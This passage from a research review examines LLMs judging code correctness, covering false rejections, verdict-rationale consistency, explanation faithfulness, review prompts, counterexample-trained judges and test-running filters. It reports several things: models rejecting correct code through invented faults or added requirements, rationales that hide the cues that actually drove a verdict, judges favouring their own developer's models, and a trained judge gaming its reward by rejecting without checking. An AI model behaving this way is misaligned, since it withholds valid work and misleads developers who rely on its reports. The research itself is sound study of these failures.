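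| "It divides by one less than the number of items, so `[2, 4]` gives 6 instead of 3." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The fourth question is whether the stated reason led to the verdict, which readers can't determine from the rationale alone. Even with the last rationale, the model could have answered "no" because a comment said that a beginner wrote the function, and identified the division only when it generated the explanation.

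### Agreement between verdict and rationale

Jin and Chen (2026) tested whether the explanations supported the verdicts, using outputs from the Explain and Full prompts. They gave GPT-4o each verdict with its rationale and asked it to label the pair consistent, contradictory or unclear, without judging the code.

The published results count inconsistent outputs (contradictory or unclear ones) but don't include totals. If the test covered both the correct and the faulty version of every problem, each model produced 328 outputs per prompt on HumanEval and 80 on QuixBugs. For MBPP, the published error rates imply 1,026 outputs from GPT-4o and 1,066 from each of the other models. These totals give the following rates.

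| Reviewer model and collection | Inconsistent under Explain | Inconsistent under Full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 11 (3.4%) | 17 (5.2%) |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 10 (1.0%) | 17 (1.7%) |
| GPT-4o, QuixBugs | 3 (3.8%) | 5 (6.3%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 44 (13.4%) | 23 (7.0%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 141 (13.2%) | 97 (9.1%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, QuixBugs | 0 (0%) | 8 (10.0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 60 (5.6%) | 89 (8.3%) |
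| Llama 3.1 8B, QuixBugs | 4 (5.0%) | 16 (20.0%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B, QuixBugs | 2 (2.5%) | 18 (22.5%) |

The two columns are not fully comparable, because the Full prompt requires an explanation only after a "no". Jin and Chen write that Gemini became more consistent on HumanEval and MBPP under the Full prompt, but it may only have given fewer explanations. Among its rejections alone, the rate on MBPP under Full is 13.8%, slightly above the rate under Explain.

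A rationale can contradict either a rejection or an acceptance. Of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, 93% were rejections whose rationale supported the code's correctness. Of Gemini's 147, 88% were acceptances whose rationale described a fault. Acceptances also made up most of the contradictions from Llama (73% of 98) and Mistral Small (72% of 158), while Claude's were more evenly split.

These percentages partly reflect how often each model rejects code. About 88% of GPT-4o's verdicts under the two prompts were rejections, so most of its contradictions would involve rejections even if its explanations contradicted both kinds of verdict at the same rate. The next table divides the contradictions by the estimated number of verdicts of each kind. The ranges for acceptances depend on how many acceptances under the Full prompt came with an explanation.

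| Reviewer model | Acceptances contradicted | Rejections contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1–2% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12–22% | 1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 15–23% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | at least 33% | 1% |

GPT-4o's explanations therefore show no marked tendency to contradict its rejections. The other three models' explanations often contradict their acceptances, so a developer who sees a "yes" from one of them should read the explanation too. Rejections almost always come with an explanation that supports them, whether or not the code is correct.

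When a model's explanation contradicts its verdict, the explanation may be the better judgement. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review 114 pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The models gave a verdict and then a short reason. In 15 of roughly 2,700 responses, the model had reached the opposite conclusion by the end of its reason. Google's Gemma 4, for example, called a module correct and then explained that it computed XOR where the specification asked for XNOR, which gives the opposite output. When Mahmud had the models write the reason first, they judged all 15 cases correctly.

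### Naming the real fault

Jin and Chen's second test uses faulty programs that a model correctly rejected under the Full prompt. Each program has one label for the type of bug, such as missing logic or the misuse of an operator, variable or value, and another for the symptom, such as incorrect output, a crash or an infinite loop. GPT-4o compared the model's rationale for each rejection with both labels.

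Each cell gives the share of rationales that matched the type of bug, then the share that matched the symptom, in per cent.

| Reviewer model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.1 / 98.2 | 70.8 / 94.7 | 58.3 / 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.0 / 97.5 | 75.2 / 93.3 | 57.9 / 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.0 / 98.7 | 67.2 / 95.8 | 38.2 / 91.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2 / 96.8 | 52.2 / 96.0 | 41.7 / 100 |
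| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 50.0 / 96.8 | 65.7 / 94.5 | 58.3 / 95.8 |

Jin and Chen conclude that models reliably describe what goes wrong but are much less reliable about why. Their own example suggests that this overrates the models' descriptions of what goes wrong and underrates their explanations of why.

The example is a function that should count the digits of a number. Its loop runs `while n != 12`, and the 12 should be 0. Jin and Chen print only that condition, so the rest of this version is a reconstruction:

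```python
def count_Digit(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 12:
        n //= 10
        count += 1
    return count
```

Each pass removes the last digit. Starting from 12345, `n` becomes 1234, 123 and then 12. The loop stops there, and the function returns 3 instead of 5.

The model's rationale was that the condition `while n != 12` stops the loop too early and that the loop should continue until the number reaches 0. It also described the fault as missing digit-counting logic. The bug is labeled as a wrong value, so the rationale counts as a mismatch. But a developer who read it would still know which line to change and how. A wrong bug type is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would mislead a developer.

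The rationale did contain a mistake about the symptom, the claim that the loop also stops too early for 11223305 and 4123459. Neither number becomes 12 as the loop removes its digits, so in the reconstructed function `n` reaches 0 and stays there, and the loop never ends. Jin and Chen present the rationale as having correctly identified the symptom as incorrect output.

A rationale can easily match the symptom "incorrect output". The bugs planted in HumanEval leave the program running, so most of them produce a wrong result, and almost any claim that the code breaks its requirement predicts one. Llama's rationales matched the symptom in 96.8% of HumanEval cases, although the model could barely tell good code from bad there. A useful control would compare each rationale with the symptoms of a different program. If the match rate stayed near 95%, the symptom score would carry almost no information.

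The results for individual bug types also allow more than one explanation. Rationales matched the label in 81% of cases where logic was missing, but 55% named the wrong type when the program contained excess logic, and 46% did when it misused an operator. Missing logic may be easier to diagnose, but a model that habitually describes faults as something missing would produce the same pattern. The digit-counting rationale describes the fault this way.

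### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Matching broad bug types is a poor test of whether an explanation identifies the specific fault. Two studies compared models' explanations with the specific defect and found different rates of correct explanations.

Mahmud audited all 1,309 cases in which a model correctly flagged a faulty Verilog module. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the specification, both versions of the module and the record of the failed simulation, but not the reviewer's name. They judged whether each explanation named the real defect, named one that did not exist, or was too vague to tell. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation judged to name a nonexistent defect. Overall, 94% of the explanations named the real defect, including all of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5.

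A correct rejection does not always come with a correct explanation, so the explanation is worth checking. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module whose reset was wrong, but they objected to a construct that the language allows and never mentioned the reset. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of the total, so nearly half of its correct rejections lacked a correct explanation.

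The results for security reviews are much worse. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 114 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, and had GPT-5 compare each stated root cause with a verified one. Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong root cause. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified a function as vulnerable but gave a `sprintf` call as the cause. The real fault was in an earlier `strncpy` call, which the model described as good practice. A developer who relied on this explanation would probably leave the vulnerability in place.

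The share of correct warnings that name the root cause is probably above 30.3%. Ten models with two prompts gave only 2,280 verdicts on vulnerable functions, so the 2,394 correct verdicts must include some that correctly called a repaired function safe and so had no root cause to name.

Much of the gap between 94% and 70% probably comes from how well the models judged the code. In the study by Lu and colleagues, only 52.5% of all verdicts were right. Half the functions in that set are vulnerable, so a model could do about as well by guessing, without finding anything. Most of Mahmud's models could tell the modules apart, so far fewer of their right verdicts were luck. The standards also differed. Mahmud's judges accepted a partial description of the defect, while GPT-5 had to reject an explanation that left out an essential cause.

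*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) points out that a model shown code without the surrounding program can label it correctly for the wrong reasons. This also happens when models only have to predict what a program does. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025), Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report that human experts found flawed reasoning behind 10% to 50% of the correct predictions by models trained for code.

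Structured explanations make it possible to check many more claims. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* had six models fill in a record for each function, listing the variables, the memory operations, the paths through the code and the verdict. A program then checked each record against the source code and for internal consistency. Records with right verdicts had errors about as often as those with wrong ones, differing by at most five percentage points on each check. For instance, the verdict conflicted with the model's own recorded findings in 64% of the records with right verdicts and 59% of those with wrong ones.

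The study also reports reasoning errors for 98% of the 103 safe functions that all six models wrongly flagged. But the checks found faults in the reasoning recorded for most correct verdicts too, so a reasoning error is little help in deciding which verdicts to distrust.

### GPT-4o as the evaluator

About a fifth of the outputs that GPT-4o labelled in Jin and Chen's tests were its own, and it found few inconsistencies in them. On MBPP under the Explain prompt, it labelled 1.0% of its own outputs inconsistent, compared with 5.6% of Claude's and 13.2% of Gemini's. GPT-4o's outputs may be more consistent, or it may be more lenient towards text like its own.

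Newer models show this kind of leniency. Both of Mahmud's judges rated explanations from their own developer's models more favourably, by up to nine percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini, although Mahmud's judges had the harder task of identifying real defects. He reduced the problem by using judges from different companies and a human check, which confirmed that 48 of the 50 explanations labelled false were false.

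Jin and Chen had GPT-4o record its confidence and a short piece of evidence for each label in the agreement test, but they report no comparison with human labels. Lu and colleagues had experts code 400 of the explanations that GPT-5 had judged, and the experts found errors in 9% of its "mismatch" labels and 1.5% of its "match" labels. A model can evidently label explanations well, but each model and task needs its own check.

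Evaluators that read free text can also miss contradictions. In one record from *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, a model set a pointer to null, used it in the next step, and still concluded that the function was safe from null-pointer errors. A judge model rated the analysis free of errors. A judge that read ordinary prose explanations found no error in 87% of the cases where automated checks had found one in the structured record. Some of these cases may not be misses, because the prose and the record are separate outputs, and filling in a long form may introduce contradictions that the prose doesn't contain. The result is still a reason to suspect that GPT-4o's counts are too low.

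The larger limitation is that GPT-4o did not receive the program in either test. In the agreement test it received a verdict and a rationale, and in the diagnosis test it also received the two labels. Without the code, it could not have detected that the digit-counting loop runs forever on two of the three inputs.

### Rationales that are consistent and false

Neither of Jin and Chen's tests shows whether an objection to correct code is true. A rationale passes the agreement test if it clearly argues that the code has a fault, even if the fault doesn't exist. GPT-4o's rationales contradicted at most 57 of its rejections, while it wrongly rejected correct programs about 1,090 times under the two prompts. Even if all the contradicted rejections were of correct programs, about 95% of its wrong rejections would have a rationale that supports them.

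Neither the diagnosis test nor Mahmud's audit examined explanations for rejecting correct code. The diagnosis test covers only faulty programs, and the audit covered the 1,309 right rejections but not the 325 wrong ones. A good score on faulty code does not carry over to correct code. GPT-4.1 rightly rejected 112 of the 114 faulty modules, and Mahmud attributes only eight or nine of those rejections to false technical claims. But it also rejected 59% of the correct modules. Those modules had passed their tests, so unless a test or specification was flawed, each of these rejections must have relied on a false claim or a requirement that was not in the specification.

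The likely reason is that a model reviewing a faulty program has a real fault to find and describe, while a model that has already answered "no" about a correct program can justify that answer only with something untrue or irrelevant.

Newer models make this mistake less often, at least on Verilog. Among the models in Mahmud's study released after Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct modules and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 5.3%, but GPT-5.4 still rejected 28.9%. No one has audited the explanations these models gave for those rejections.

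Even a strong model's factual claims need checking. For *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, two security experts read explanations of 64 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a published vulnerability, in 44% of its explanations, and 61% of those claims were wrong. For one function, the model flagged both the faulty and the repaired version and cited the same published vulnerability for both, but that vulnerability was a different kind of defect from the one in the faulty version.

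Many rationales could be tested if they included a counterexample that gave both the code's output and the required output. In the digit-counting rationale, the claim about 12345 passes this test, but the claims about the other two numbers fail. If the program is correct, at least one of the two outputs given in a counterexample must be wrong.

Jin and Chen recommend asking for a counterexample and the exact clause of the requirement that the code breaks. They do not report how many of the 4,190 rationales for wrong rejections included a usable counterexample, so we don't know how many of them a developer could have refuted by running the code once.

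Another check, which needs no new data, is to compare a model's objections to the faulty and corrected versions of the same program. If it raises the same objection to both, the objection cannot be about the fault. In the security study, the reasoning errors were exactly the same for both versions in 32.3% of 777 such pairs. Jin and Chen have the pairs to make this comparison for ordinary code but do not report it.

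### Whether the stated reason drove the verdict

A rationale could be consistent, true and relevant, and still not be the reason for the verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Faithfulness matters for over-rejection because anyone who wants to correct the cause has to know what it is.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the written reasoning to the answer. The reasoning is necessary if changing it would change the answer. Rationales under the Explain and Full prompts cannot meet this condition, because the model writes them after the verdict. Such a rationale might still be accurate if the model detected the fault while producing the verdict and then described it.

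To test whether such a report is accurate, researchers change something that should not affect the answer, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions what they changed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the earlier results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that when a biased prompt pushed models towards an answer, the models rationalised it without mentioning the bias. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or removed steps to see whether the model needed them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20% of the time.

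Models acting as judges also often fail to mention what influenced their choices. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two texts and explain the choice. They labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other as written in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first text 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but none of its explanations mentioned dates. Gemini 2.0 Flash's choices shifted by 13 points, and its explanations never mentioned dates either. *The Silent Judge* (2025) also found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually justified their choices by the quality of the text, without mentioning the label that had influenced them.

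Some models do mention the label. Gemma 3 27B referred to the dates in 46% of its explanations of factual answers and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On creative writing, Gemma never mentioned the dates and Qwen did in only 5% of cases, though the labels still affected both models' choices. A rationale that contains no suspicious reasons is therefore poor evidence that irrelevant details had no effect.

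These experiments used prose, but models that review code also respond to irrelevant labels. Moon and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted fewer correct programs when a comment attributed the program to a beginner. If its rationales follow the pattern above, they would cite errors in the logic or boundary conditions and not mention the comment. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment and counting how many changed verdicts come with a rationale that mentions the comment.

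The most direct evidence that written reasoning can affect a verdict on code comes from changing where the reasoning appears. Mahmud moved the explanation ahead of the verdict and left the other instructions unchanged. GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 33.3%, while its false acceptance rate rose from 1.8% to 10.5%. When Mahmud kept the verdict first and asked for a step-by-step check afterwards, the explanation more than doubled in length, but the false rejection rate barely changed, at 61.4%.

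Kumar (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found a similar effect when models judged summaries. Misleading labels changed both the models' rankings and their explanations. Requiring the models to give evidence before stating a preference made both much more stable.

A reviewer may write its reasoning first and still reach a verdict that doesn't depend on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model may keep writing its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer, and that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A reviewer that immediately recognises a familiar type of program could still write a page of analysis that has no effect on the verdict.

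Mismatches between explanation and answer may also be a particular problem in code. *RFEval* (2026) looked for breaks between a model's reasoning and its explanation, and between its explanation and its final answer. When models wrote code, 53% of the breaks were between the explanation and the answer, compared with 11% in mathematics. These models were writing programs, and nobody appears to have made the same measurement for models that review them.

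## Prompts designed to reduce wrong rejections

If one prompt can raise the false rejection rate, a different one might lower it. Jin and Chen wrote two prompts for this purpose in their 2025 study. Both have the model analyse the requirement and the code before it gives a verdict, and neither asks for a repair.

### Obligation audit and behaviour comparison

The Two-Phase Reflective Prompt borrows from contract-based review, in which a reviewer checks code against stated obligations. The model first lists the obligations the requirement places on the code, including inputs, outputs, edge cases and constraints. It then marks each obligation as satisfied or not and decides whether the code fulfils all the essential ones.

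The Behavioral Comparison Prompt is based on black-box testing, which compares what a program does with what it should do. The model first summarises the functions and boundary conditions the program should implement, then describes what the code actually does and how its key steps work, and finally compares the two descriptions point by point.

Take the constructed requirement "Return the position of the first negative number in a list, or −1 if there is none" and this function:

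```python
def first_negative(numbers):
    for i, n in enumerate(numbers):
        if n < 0:
            return i
    return -1
```

An invented response to the second prompt could go like this:

1. The program should find the earliest number below zero and return its index. It should return −1 if no number is below zero, which includes an empty list.
2. The loop goes through the list from the start and returns the index of the first number below zero. If the loop ends without finding one, the function returns −1.
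3. The descriptions agree on which index to return, on lists without a negative number and on the empty list, so the code meets the requirement.

To reject the function for not raising an error on an empty list, a model would have to include that error in the first description, where it would be easy to see that the requirement never mentions it. The first description can still be wrong, though. If that description counted positions from 1, the same function would fail the comparison. The second description can hide a real fault. If the condition were `n <= 0`, the function would stop at a zero, but the model might still carelessly summarize it as "returns the first negative number".

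### Results on correct code

The table shows the share of correct programs that each model accepted, in per cent. The baseline is the verdict-only Direct prompt.

| Reviewer model and collection | Direct | Obligation audit | Behaviour comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 52.4 | 72.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 63.7 | 48.3 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o, QuixBugs | 62.5 | 70.0 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | 59.1 | 67.7 | 73.8 |
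| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MBPP | 66.5 | 69.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, QuixBugs | 72.5 | 82.5 | 85.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 78.0 | 82.9 | 78.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MBPP | 56.9 | 66.1 | 62.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QuixBugs | 80.0 | 77.5 | 82.5 |

Each prompt raised acceptance of correct code in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The obligation audit lowered it by 15.4 points for GPT-4o on MBPP, which is about 80 more wrong rejections, and by one program for Claude on QuixBugs. The behaviour comparison lowered it by 4 points for Gemini on MBPP and left Claude's HumanEval result unchanged. Jin and Chen are therefore wrong to write that both prompts do markedly better across all models and datasets.

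The paper also describes GPT-4o's rise from 52.4% to 72.0% as an improvement of 61 percentage points, when it is 19.6. The figure of 61 probably comes from subtracting GPT-4o's result under the Full prompt, 11.0%, instead of 52.4%.

The size of the HumanEval gains also depends on an unstable baseline, because GPT-4o rejected only 26.2% of the correct programs under the Direct prompt in 2026. The obligation audit's 28.0% is no better than that later baseline, though the behaviour comparison's 14.6% would still be an improvement. The behaviour comparison's result on QuixBugs is more convincing, because the baseline hardly changed between the studies and GPT-4o's wrong rejections fell from 15 of 40 to 4.

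The audit's loss on MBPP may come from its first phase. An MBPP description is often one vague sentence, and a model that has to list edge cases and constraints may invent some to fill the list. A long list also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If it had an independent 5% chance of wrongly marking each of five obligations as unmet, it would find at least one failure in 23% of correct programs. The word "essential" in the final question lets the model overlook some of these failures, but the question doesn't define which obligations are essential. This explanation is untested, and it doesn't account for why Gemini and Claude both did better on MBPP with the audit.

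### Better judgement or easier approval

Because the experiment contained no faulty programs, the results cannot show whether the new prompts improved the models' judgement or only made approval easier.

The behaviour comparison could let through enough extra faulty programs to matter. In 2026, GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of faulty HumanEval programs under the Direct prompt. If the same rate held here and the behaviour comparison only loosened the model's decision threshold, the rise in acceptance of correct programs from 52.4% to 85.4% would bring the false acceptance rate to about 16%. Among 1,000 programs, 900 of them correct, GPT-4o would wrongly reject about 300 fewer correct programs and accept about 14 more faulty ones. Many teams would welcome that trade, but they would need to know about the extra faulty programs.

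Jin and Chen credit the improvement partly to dropping the repair step. That could explain a gain over the Full prompt but not over the Direct prompt, which never asked for a repair. The two new prompts differ from the Direct prompt mainly in having the model analyse the code before it answers. In Mahmud's Verilog experiment, which did include faulty code, a similar change made GPT-4.1 more lenient but no better at distinguishing correct code from faulty code (d′ went from about 1.9 to 1.7).

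### Test cases and "slow thinking"

Analysis before the verdict can also make a model stricter. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write at least three test cases from the task description alone, covering typical, boundary and unusual inputs. The model then received these tests with the code and worked through them without running anything. As reported earlier, Gemini then rejected many more correct programs and accepted somewhat fewer faulty ones. Its separation score dropped from 43 to 34.

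The likely reason is that the method needs two correct predictions for each test, one of the required output and one of the code's output. A mistake in either looks like a fault in the program.

The researchers examined whether the tests made Gemini less sensitive to comments and names that don't affect the program. The table shows how much each cue changed the share of programs accepted, in percentage points.

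| Cue | Correct programs, ordinary prompt | Correct programs, test prompt | Faulty programs, ordinary prompt | Faulty programs, test prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment "correct code" | +8.4 | +8.1 | +11.7 | +6.7 |
| Random 24-letter names | +4.6 | +5.7 | +11.7 | +7.4 |
| Comments that misdescribe the code | −10.9 | −3.3 | −13.0 | −3.5 |

Under the test prompt, the two cues that encouraged approval worked about as well as before on correct programs and lost less than half of their effect on faulty ones. The misleading comments lost most of their effect, perhaps because the model wrote its tests before it saw the comments. The ordinary prompt still led to fewer wrong rejections. With misleading comments in the code, Gemini accepted 68.8% of correct programs under the ordinary prompt and 60.5% under the test prompt.

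The CodeJudge prompt, which encourages "slow thinking", also did little to improve agreement with the tests in the study by Crupi and colleagues. GPT-4-turbo's agreement stayed low, and GPT-3.5-turbo, the model CodeJudge was built on, reached a kappa of only 0.07 in Java and 0.06 in Python. On Java, none of the eight judges agreed with the tests more under this prompt than under a plain instruction to think step by step. The paper reports the rates of wrong rejections and wrong acceptances only for the plain instruction, so it is unclear how the CodeJudge prompt changed the balance between them.

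### Describing the state of the program

A more structured method produced better judgement in a study that measured both kinds of error. *HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is an ordinary-language adaptation of Hoare logic, a formal method that states what must be true before and after each piece of a program. The model first works out from the requirement what valid inputs look like. It then goes through the code and describes what is true of the variables after each piece. For a loop, it describes the first three passes and generalises from them. The system inserts these descriptions into the code as comments and asks the model for a verdict on the annotated program.

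In `first_negative`, the description after the loop would be that every number in the list is zero or greater, so returning −1 is right. With the faulty condition `n <= 0`, it would be that every number is greater than zero, which no longer matches the requirement and makes the fault easier to see.

Bouras and colleagues illustrate the benefit of annotations with a program that should find the largest product of any sublist. A wrongly indented line updates the best result once, after the loop, instead of on every pass. Without annotations, Qwen2.5-72B found the bug in 35% of 60 attempts and Llama 3.1 70B in 50%. Annotations raised these rates to 85% and 100%.

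A single faulty program can't be used to measure wrong rejections. For their main test, the researchers collected 645 solutions to Codeforces contest problems from early 2024, half of them faulty. Each faulty solution was submitted immediately before a correct one, so the bugs tend to be subtle. Each table cell gives the false rejection rate, then the false acceptance rate, in per cent.

| Reviewer model | Verdict requested directly | "Think step by step" | HoarePrompt |
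|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7 / 15.1 | 43.7 / 47.8 | 30.0 / 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 76.7 / 12.8 | 56.2 / 31.8 | 40.7 / 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.8 / 22.6 | 28.6 / 52.7 | 33.3 / 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9 / 51.3 | 27.2 / 57.8 | 10.5 / 69.2 |

(The published error rates for Llama's step-by-step result contradict the other measures in the same row. The values here are the ones that fit those measures.)

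Telling the three Qwen models to think step by step cut their wrong rejections by 20 to 37 points but raised their wrong acceptances by 19 to 33 points. A test without faulty code would have shown only the improvement. For all four models, d′ (a measure of how well they distinguish correct from faulty code), calculated from the two error rates, stayed between 0.2 and 0.5, so the prompt had mostly made the Qwen models more lenient.

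HoarePrompt raised d′ for every model, to between 0.4 and 0.8. This improved the models' judgement, but from a very low starting point. For comparison, GPT-4o's d′ on the much easier HumanEval programs was 2.6. HoarePrompt also didn't always reduce wrong rejections. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, it made Qwen2.5-72B reject more correct programs and accept fewer faulty ones.

Llama's false rejection rate of 10.5% is the lowest in the table, but it also accepted more than two-thirds of the faulty programs. If nine in ten incoming programs were correct, about 75% of its rejections would still be wrong, compared with 86% when the model is asked directly.

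HoarePrompt is also expensive, because providers charge by the token, the unit of text that models process, and it used 64 times as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning. A version that describes each loop in one go used about six times as many and kept about half of the gain in d′. All four models date from 2024, and current models often reason at length anyway, so it is uncertain how much current models would gain.

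### Demands for evidence

Jin and Chen advise asking for the violated clause and a counterexample, and suggest that prompts separate a possible risk from a confirmed violation, but they tested neither idea. Nobody appears to have published both error rates for a prompt that adds only the request for a clause and a counterexample.

Asking the model to quote the requirement would catch objections based on requirements it added, because it would have no real clause to quote and a text search would expose an invented one. Asking for a counterexample would address the more common false claims about the code's logic or how it handles boundary cases. Neither demand would necessarily catch a misread requirement, because the model can quote a real clause, misunderstand it, and give an input on which the code does what the model describes.

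The prompt should probably ask for evidence before the verdict, so that a model that fails to find a counterexample can still answer "yes". Merely telling the model that it must give evidence could also shift its threshold for rejecting code in either direction, as asking for an explanation did.

Some systems already require a model to give more than free-form prose. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) has a model complete a certificate with explicit premises, a trace of the code for each test and a formal conclusion. The model's main task is to decide whether two patches would produce the same test results. This is narrower than deciding whether a program meets a requirement, because the model doesn't have to interpret what the user wanted.

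*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) converts a model's claims about the code into logical statements and compares them with statements derived from the code itself. This could catch a false claim that a line exists. But the method also needs a precise condition to verify, which is fairly easy to write for memory errors and much harder to derive from a sentence of ordinary language. In *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), the model gathers evidence, but fixed rules, not the model, determine whether it is sufficient for a verdict. A rule of this kind could block any rejection that lacks a counterexample, but it would also let through faults for which the model has no example.

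### Judges trained to give counterexamples

The strongest evidence for demanding a counterexample comes from training rather than prompting. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ARBITER, a judge for contest programs based on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Unlike the reviewer models above, ARBITER can run code, but it has no access to the official tests or a reference solution. It returns a verdict and a diagnosis. If it rejects a program for any reason other than a compilation error, it must also supply a short script that generates an input on which the program fails.

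When the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts, the model learned a shortcut. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, it could favour rejection without checking anything. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

The final reward gives little for an unsupported rejection. A correct rejection earns 0.05 alone, and up to 0.20 if the script produces a valid input that doesn't break the program. If the input does break the program, the reward can reach 1.00, which is also the reward for a correct acceptance. A model that has looked for a counterexample and found none therefore does better to accept the program, unless it thinks the program has less than about a one in five chance of being correct.

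Deng and colleagues tested ARBITER on 900 programs from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests, a third of them correct. On the harder problems, the untrained model with the same tools was right 65.3% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that rejected everything would have been. After training, it was right 84.5% of the time. The precision and recall from a comparison run with this reward imply a false rejection rate of 23.3% and a false acceptance rate of 11.0%.

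The researchers also tried a penalty for accepting faulty programs. The false acceptance rate fell to 7.4%, but the false rejection rate rose to 37.1%. Among the 630 harder programs, the judge caught 15 more faulty ones with the penalty and rejected 29 more correct ones. d′ fell slightly, from about 2.0 to 1.8, so the penalty made the judge stricter but no better at telling correct programs from faulty ones. They left it out.

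ARBITER's counterexamples make its rejections easier to assess. On the harder problems, it produced a working counterexample for 79.4% of the faulty programs, up from 45.9% before training. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of its diagnoses. Counterexamples worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones, so a working counterexample is a good sign that the explanation is also right. However, the researchers confirmed that an input broke a program by comparing its output with that of a reference solution. A developer reviewing new code has no reference solution and must work out the required output some other way.

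*JURIST* (2026) trains small models as judges by rewarding them for picking the correct program from a set of candidates. Accuracy on this task, as on CodeJudgeBench, doesn't measure how often a judge rejects correct code.

### Repeated reviews and voting

A simpler idea is to ask the same model several times and take the majority verdict. How much this helps depends on whether the wrong rejections are random. Suppose a model has an independent 26% chance of rejecting a correct program in each review. A majority vote of five reviews would then reject only 11% of correct programs. If the model instead rejects the same 26% of correct programs every time, voting changes nothing. For a correct program that the model rejects in 60% of reviews, a majority vote of five would raise the chance of rejection to 68%.

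Voting can therefore remove erratic rejections but not those that come from a consistent misreading. Requiring more than a simple majority to reject would lower the false rejection rate further but let more faulty programs through. No one seems to have published both error rates for reviewer models that vote on single programs.

The closest result again comes from Deng and colleagues, who used votes to choose among candidate programs. ARBITER reviewed each candidate eight times, and the system picked one with the most acceptances. With 64 candidates for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, a random pick was right 66.2% of the time. One review per candidate raised this to 82.6%, and eight reviews raised it only slightly further, to 84.6%. Perfect selection would achieve 86.3%. This experiment, too, measures only ranking, so it gives no false rejection rate.

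A system can have a second model criticise the first instead of repeating one review. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it and a third judges the exchange. Critics endorsed wrong solutions more often than they fabricated objections to correct ones, whichever models were paired. On programming problems, 35% to 70% of the judges' wrong acceptances involved running only the test cases the debaters had supplied. A second model may therefore reduce false objections but still miss faults if the judge checks only what the other models show it.

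## Running the code to check a rejection

The prompts described so far leave the model's claims about the code unchecked. Most wrong rejections are based on a false claim that the program misbehaves, and running the program can refute many of those claims. Jin and Chen (2026) built such a check into the review and called it the Fix-guided Verification Filter.

### How the filter works

The filter uses the Full prompt, under which a model that answers "no" also writes a repaired program. The filter ignores the model's rationale and runs the original and repaired programs on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests, which GPT-4o writes under instructions to stay within the requirement and its examples.

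1. Ask the reviewer model for a verdict, a rationale and a repair. If it answers "yes", or answers "no" without a repair, the verdict stands.
2. Run the original program and the repair on both sets of tests.
3. If both versions pass and give the same outputs on GPT-4o's inputs, the repair was unnecessary, so change the verdict to "yes".
4. If the original passes and the repair fails, the repair broke working code, so change the verdict to "yes".
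5. If the original fails and the repair passes, the repair fixed a fault, so keep the "no".
6. If both versions fail GPT-4o's tests, either those tests demand too much or the repair is also wrong. Fall back on the benchmark's tests alone, show the model the tests that failed and let it judge again, at most twice. If the case is still unresolved, keep the "no".

Take the constructed requirement "Return how many times a letter occurs in a word" and this correct function:

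```python
def count_letter(word, letter):
    return word.count(letter)
```

The benchmark has one test, which expects 3 for `count_letter("banana", "a")`. If a model rejects the function, the outcome depends on the model's repair and on GPT-4o's tests, which are all invented for this example.

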